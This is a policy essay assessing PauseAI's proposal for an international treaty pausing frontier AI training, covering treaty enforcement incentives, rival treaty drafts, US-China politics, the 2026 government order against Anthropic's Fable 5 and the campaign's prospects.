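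### Why states would keep to it

Even perfect inspection achieves little if cheating pays. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that two states each choose whether to pause or race, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 4 each if both had paused.

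Suppose the treaty imposes a penalty of 2 on any state caught racing, and inspectors catch a racing state with probability *p*. Racing against a state that pauses is then worth 5 − 2*p* on average, which is less than the 4 from pausing when *p* is above one half. Racing against another racer is worth 1 − 2*p*, which is less than the 0 from pausing when *p* is above one half. So if inspectors catch a racing state more than half the time, each state does better to pause whatever the other does.

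In this game, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 1 to deter cheating. A penalty of 10 would therefore work even if inspectors caught only slightly more than one cheat in ten. Because a severe enough penalty can make up for weak verification, PauseAI's silence on penalties is a serious omission.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs, though. If a state thought that winning the race was worth 20, a penalty of 2 wouldn't stop it even if detection were certain. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that states should agree in advance on penalties larger than the gains from defecting. But other states might be unable to punish one that already controlled a superintelligence, so they would have to impose the penalty before then.

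If leaders instead came to agree with Fournes that the winner would probably die along with everyone else, racing alone might be worth only 3. Each state would then prefer to pause as long as the other did, and would race only for fear of being left behind. Inspectors would mostly serve to reassure each state that the other was pausing. The players Fournes considers trapped are in this position, and a treaty between them would need much weaker penalties.

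### Two rival treaties

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes from Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety group in California.

| | PauseAI | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No training above the limit | Training continues under audit | No training above the limit |
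| Compute limit | 10²⁵ FLOP | Safety institutes set it | Ban above 10²⁴, monitoring above 10²² |
| Who decides | A new international agency | A network of national AI safety institutes | The US and China, each with a veto |
| Research on algorithms | Possible limits on publication later | No ban | Ban on work that advances towards superintelligence |
| Training resumes when | Safety is guaranteed, under democratic control | The institutes accept the risk | Alignment research has a record of success over years |

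The conditional treaty would restrict AI development the least. Work would stop only if the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, and Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* presents it as a proposal to pause at that point. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI safety institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. PauseAI would also test models but warns against relying on the tests alone. Governments seem closer to the conditional approach. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

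MIRI's draft treaty is stricter than PauseAI's proposal and does more to prevent cheating. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 40% efficiency, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. But if algorithms became six times more efficient each year for two more years, the same chips could match the results of today's 10²⁵ FLOP run in about 17 months, so the cap on chips would work only if the research ban also worked.

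The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. PauseAI's proposal has no separate rule for this, so it is unclear how much a lab could keep improving an existing model. MIRI does specify how states would respond to violators, first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with whatever other means they have to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up America's lead, and that it might last for decades. If Fournes wants an enforceable treaty, this draft is the closest to a worked-out version. PauseAI should probably adopt much of it, or explain which parts go too far.

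### A pause between what and what?

Noyon asks this question in the title of his essay on *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040. In Noyon's summary, models improve from 2030 to 2035, and a pause then lasts until alignment science matures. Meanwhile, the last office jobs disappear. The pause would fall between mass automation and superintelligence.

PauseAI's proposed pause would apply to models more capable than GPT-4 and last until safety could be guaranteed. Companies passed GPT-4's level long ago. Taken literally, the proposal would let them keep the stronger models they have already built and forbid newcomers to train anything comparable. That would give the incumbents the protection from competition that Mistral's Arthur Mensch accuses them of seeking. Fournes's newer phrase, "the most capable systems", avoids tying the limit to a 2023 model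 but doesn't define a new one. PauseAI also doesn't define what would count as a guarantee of safety.

Noyon also complains that people who warn of extinction shift from discussing familiar threats, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, to discussing a machine that chooses to wipe us out. A pause that leaves existing models in use would do little to prevent attacks that people can already carry out with those models. It would mainly keep such attacks from getting worse, and its main justification has to be the risk from future systems.

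An interim measure could slow today's race until a proper treaty is in place. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of companies' compute used to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year, which governments should use to set up something more durable.

### Could a pause backfire?

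PauseAI concedes in its proposal that a badly implemented pause can backfire, most simply if careful countries stop while others continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. PauseAI therefore wants the treaty to be global. Yet it also urges individual countries, particularly the United States, to pause now, while admitting that they can't be expected to hold out for long. These two positions are consistent only if a national pause is a short-term measure until the treaty is in place.

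Monitoring could also give governments dangerous powers over researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. PauseAI insists on democratic control, but many of the UN member states it wants to sign the treaty aren't democracies, and it doesn't say how they would make decisions together.

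The hardest problem is that algorithms could keep improving during a pause. If they became three times as efficient every year for five years, the same chips would do 243 times as much useful training when the pause ended or somebody broke it. AI capabilities could then jump much more suddenly than if the race had continued. PauseAI's answer is to limit the publication of algorithms and improvements in hardware, but it treats these limits as long-term policies to consider. For a pause of more than a year or two, they would have to start at once and cover secret research as well as published work.

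## How does Fournes answer the charge that a pause is unworkable?

### Fatalism and the five conditions

Many people who accept that superintelligence is dangerous still think nobody can stop the race to build it. Da Rui and Fournes call this belief self-fulfilling, since people who are sure a pause is impossible don't work toward one.

The reply works for the players Fournes considers trapped, who may keep racing only because they are pessimistic about the others, but more optimism won't stop the reckless ones. It is a good reason to try for a treaty, but little help in estimating the chance of getting one.

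Da Rui and Fournes think a pause requires five conditions. They say PauseAI can bring about three of them, and they leave the other two mostly to experts and policy organisations.

| Condition | Main supplier |
|---|---|
| A public mandate so visible that leaders gain politically by signing | PauseAI |
| Enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position | Experts and policy organisations |
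| Enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive | PauseAI |
| A technical and governance framework that is ready to use | Experts and policy organisations |
| The capacity to turn a sudden crisis into political action | PauseAI |

The plan is demanding because it needs all five conditions. If each had an independent 70% chance of being met, all five would be met about 17% of the time, or about 3% of the time if each had a 50% chance. The real odds should be better than these figures suggest because meeting one condition makes others more likely. A public outcry, for example, would also sway elites. An Australian supporter who commented on the post initially put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15%, and thought it had since risen but was still far below 50%.

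The public mandate matters most to Fournes. He and da Rui imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because acting would use up her political capital and her voters never mention the subject. Six months of letters from constituents would change that. The letters needn't be eloquent, because experts make the argument and the letters only need to show that voters care.

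Their main example is Saskia Bricmont, an MEP who they say agreed with them at their Brussels conference but asked for more public support. PauseAI's own report of the event instead quotes her as saying that "political momentum is gathering towards a moratorium" and that politicians should work with the companies' chief executives on a framework. She may well have said both. In the comments, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia gives a better example, describing a first meeting with a politician's office where a staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, although polls showed widespread worry. These are only anecdotes, but they fit the idea that many people are concerned and very few tell their representatives.

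PauseAI's claim to supply political will in the major powers is much harder to believe, because the group has no organised presence in Asia and the American organisation that shares its name is separate.

### Will China race on?

Da Rui and Fournes say they ask for a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause", which is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's older proposal that individual countries pause now. They also argue that American hawks have helped create the race with China they warn about, because a country that hears its rival promise to win will respond in kind.

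As evidence that Beijing might agree to stop, they cite three things:

- In 2024, a Communist Party plenum called for oversight systems to ensure that AI is safe.
- In 2025, a revised Chinese governance framework added loss of control, and misuse for weapons of mass destruction, to the risks it tracks.
- Leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, have repeatedly signed international statements about catastrophic and even existential risk.

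This shows that some influential people in China take the danger seriously. But oversight falls far short of a halt, and neither policy text commits China to stop training anything. Da Rui and Fournes mention a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on a network of data centres. Spending on that scale is better evidence of a government's priorities than a line in a plenum document, and it would make stopping more expensive. Still, data centres can run existing models, which the treaty would leave in service. The plan shows what China expects to do without a treaty, but it isn't evidence of how China would respond to a serious American offer.

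Xi Jinping has at least been asking for talks. In November 2025 he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules, according to Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025). A year later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he called on China and the United States to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also called AI an engine of growth there and urged countries to adopt it more widely.

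American officials have reasons to distrust China. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported the complaint that Chinese officials used safety talks under the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States. It also pointed out that both countries are testing frontier models for offensive hacking, so neither is in a good position to urge restraint. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden official who worked on AI policy towards China has argued for combining targeted dialogue with maximum pressure, an approach that involves far less trust than a pause would need.

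Fournes's theory also fits China poorly, because a constituency in his sense needs voters and China's leaders don't face competitive elections. Da Rui and Fournes want to build chapters across Asia and accept that organisers will face different constraints in different countries, but they don't explain how public pressure would influence Xi. In China, their plan depends almost entirely on persuading the elite, which they mostly leave to others.

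### The American veto

At a summit in India in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Fournes replied in a speech at the European Parliament a few days later. He argued that countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had changed how companies everywhere handle data without American participation. He said that when enough countries build a credible framework, it influences even reluctant powers. He added that American administrations change, and that the framework must be ready when they do.

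Neither precedent is much like halting a strategic technology. The Obama administration helped negotiate the Paris Agreement and joined it, although Donald Trump has since withdrawn the United States twice. Members choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. Most importantly, cuts in emissions add up, so the agreement does some good even if a large country stays out. But if one country outside a pause treaty trains an uncontrollable superintelligence, the other countries' restraint will only have delayed it.

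The GDPR works because foreign companies want European customers. The EU could keep a dangerous model off the European market in the same way, but it couldn't stop a lab in California from training one. Europe's control over chipmaking equipment gives it more influence over training, but only through the future supply of chips.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer parallel, because it banned a whole class of weapons that great powers had been developing. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing. So states will sometimes agree to give up a strategic technology, but without verification the agreement may do very little to stop them from developing it.

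Fournes's point about changing administrations is sensible, but it fits badly with the forecast he cited in his speech, that AGI would arrive in two to five years. The next American president takes office in January 2029, nearly three years after the speech, so AGI might arrive before there is a president willing to back the framework.

### A three-to-one penalty

One reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but hadn't donated, because companies build frontier AI in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, and PauseAI operates in neither. The reader guessed that a treaty is about three times as likely to go through if American policymakers start it than if Australian policymakers do, but admitted to having no evidence for the number.

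PauseAI's Australian supporters discussed the question. One replied that Australia has some influence on both the United States and China, because it is on good terms with the first and trades heavily with the second. Another suggested that countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore could propose terms that neither superpower would have to treat as a surrender. A third conceded that it is best to approach American policymakers directly, and said the question was a good one for PauseAI's leadership.

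Even with a penalty of three to one, a dollar of campaigning does more good in Australia if it shifts policy there more than three times as far as it would in the US. That is quite plausible given how much the AI industry spends on influence in Washington. But the penalty may not be a fixed ratio. If the US government refuses outright, a tenth supportive country adds very little to the first nine.

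Da Rui and Fournes also think middle powers could help because the negotiations need a convener. Britain showed with its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park that a country other than the United States or China can bring governments together on AI safety. This is the best argument for the locations of PauseAI's chapters, and it makes Britain far more useful to the campaign than most of the other countries that have one.

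### The Fable ban

In June 2026, the US government forced two frontier models out of use within days, though no public movement had asked it to. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, officials ordered the company to cut off access to it, and to the less widely available Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to Gizmodo's *Cybersecurity Experts Are Baffled by Trump's Ban of Anthropic's New AI Models* (2026). *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026) identifies the order as an export control directive.

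The stated trigger for the order was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The visible pressure was against the order. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and called the order disproportionate (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). More than a hundred cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse it (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). Combs (2026) asked in the title of an article for The National whether Trump was using national security as an excuse to punish the company.

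A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, offered Fournes a counterexample to his theory that policymakers need a constituency before they act. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say they never act without one, and said he hadn't meant that. His narrower claim is about a binding, lasting and internationally coordinated pause. Such a pause would constrain a powerful industry and the US government's own pursuit of supremacy, so he thinks even sympathetic politicians won't act unless something counters those interests.

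The ban fits this narrower claim fairly well. It kept an American technology away from foreigners, which a government intent on supremacy might do anyway, and it restricted the use of two models without stopping anyone from training new ones. Fournes also argues that if one executive acts overnight without a constituency, another can reverse the decision just as quickly. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November 2026, so the ban didn't halt development for long.

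But the concession weakens his case somewhat. He grants that influence at the top of government is more effective than influence lower down, but defends his choice by arguing that the top is hard to steer and that others, mostly the industry, have already spent far more on steering it. Da Rui and Fournes also admit that countries agreed a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it. They say AI is different because the incentives to continue are much stronger. That is probably true, but it leaves them without a precedent for a movement that did what they propose.

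The episode also supports Fournes's case in a way he doesn't mention. It showed that the US government has the legal and practical means to make a leading lab switch off its best model almost immediately, so a lack of power over the companies is not what makes a national pause difficult.

### Capture, and the word "pause"

Another commenter relayed a worry from a private group chat that a large, vague mass of public anger is easy to co-opt, and that the AI industry might turn it into rules that entrench the leading labs. Fournes replies that a movement built around one precise demand is harder to co-opt. If politicians passed a licensing law that suited the biggest companies and called it a pause, supporters could see that training hadn't stopped.

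PauseAI has added structural protections. Every chapter agrees to a charter, and the central organisation can revoke a chapter's right to use the name. Requests from the national press go to a communications director.

These measures can keep the demand stable, but they can't control why people make it. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. One of PauseAI's 2026 campaigns encourages this to some extent by using fear of job losses to introduce the subject of existential risk. A supporter who wants a pause to save jobs might accept a generous unemployment scheme instead, or might oppose restarting AI development even after someone had solved alignment.

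Da Rui and Fournes write that at the citizens' assembly after the London march of 28 February 2026, people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". Someone who attended disputes this. The attendee says that tables of about eight people shared and listed their worries, and that nobody seemed to change their mind. Existential risk made the lists because people who already believed in it had raised it. The attendee adds that the organisers had agreed on the pause demand before the march, and PauseAI (2026) did describe the march in its press release that day as a call for chief executives to back a pause. The attendee also complained that PauseAI's speaker hadn't mentioned existential risk.

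Other allies dislike the name. The CeSIA commenter thinks there are more palatable ways to present the policy to politicians, and pointed out that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, had attracted far more support for a similar statement on superintelligence. Fournes attributed the difference to PauseAI's smaller reach rather than a worse reputation, noting that FLI spent $17 million in 2024, many times PauseAI's total budget to date.

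That could easily explain a shortage of ordinary signatures. It explains the shortage of famous ones less well, because a well-known scientist can sign a statement for free. Fournes says people like Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep their distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position. This nearly concedes the objection, since even people who share his fears see a disadvantage in being associated with him. His division of labour, in which policy organisations use gentler language with politicians while PauseAI stays blunt in its public campaigning, is a reasonable way to manage that problem.

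### Autumn 2026

Fournes's theory is that a sudden event will open a brief window, which a movement already in place can use. The event came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that his post passed 150 million views within two days, and complained that he hadn't told people what to do. Lichtenberg (2026), also in Fortune, noted that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and attributed the different reaction to Coxon's reach and a more receptive political climate.

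PauseAI already had an answer to Forlini's question. It had also urged lab employees that summer to quit and speak out, though nothing links its appeal to Coxon's decision. Soon after Coxon resigned, Fournes called for a pause treaty between Trump and Xi and a treaty summit convened by Andy Burnham, adding that a deal might win Trump a Nobel Peace Prize. However, PauseAI lacked the money to take full advantage of the moment. In the summer, its funds were due to run out in October, and a large donation was expected to fund it for about two more months.

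Washington and Beijing moved slightly closer on AI that month. They sought a dialogue on shared concerns, Euronews' *Les États-Unis et la Chine veulent instaurer un "dialogue IA"* (2026) reported, and then agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Euronews' *Washington et Pékin vont se doter d'un canal de communication* (2026). The channel could prevent a misunderstanding and might build some trust, but it doesn't restrict anyone's AI training.

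Pause IA and a group called Stop The AI Race planned to march through Paris on 14 November to demand an AI deal between Trump and Xi, who were about to meet at the APEC summit. The organisers' notice, *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA* (L'Agenda Militant Indépendant), also announced marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day. Five days later, Trump clearly rejected what the marchers wanted. He told APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good", though its bad elements needed careful management, and that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", meaning superintelligence (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

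French public opinion looks more favourable. CeSIA surveyed people in France, and its commenter says they agree that AI developers should slow down or pause. Fournes takes this as proof that the constituency already exists and only needs organising. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and the same commenter thinks the public gives the issue a low priority. Fournes's own standard is support that politicians can see and count. In mid-2026, that meant a little over a hundred paying members in France, about 300 marchers in London, and thousands of emails spread over fourteen countries. The movement was growing, with about 200 people a month applying to volunteer, but few politicians would fear losing their seats over it.

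Fournes never claimed that a window alone would be enough, and most of his five conditions were plainly missing, so it would be unfair to say that the autumn refuted his theory. The autumn did show that a crisis can bring enormous attention without bringing a treaty much closer, and how much one insider could do with a single post. The effect of that post is some evidence for putting more effort into whistleblowers and less into local chapters.

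Britain came closest to giving Fournes what he asked for. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that, after a meeting hosted by Emmanuel Macron in early November, the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. On 30 November, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

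Burnham has accepted much of Fournes's diagnosis and the role of convenor, but not the call for a pause. Nothing in the compact as he described it would stop a training run. Its independent checks and disclosure of incidents would still help prepare for a treaty, because a pause would need inspectors and a habit of sharing information. The G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member, so even for this modest compact Burnham will have to win over Trump or settle for one without him.
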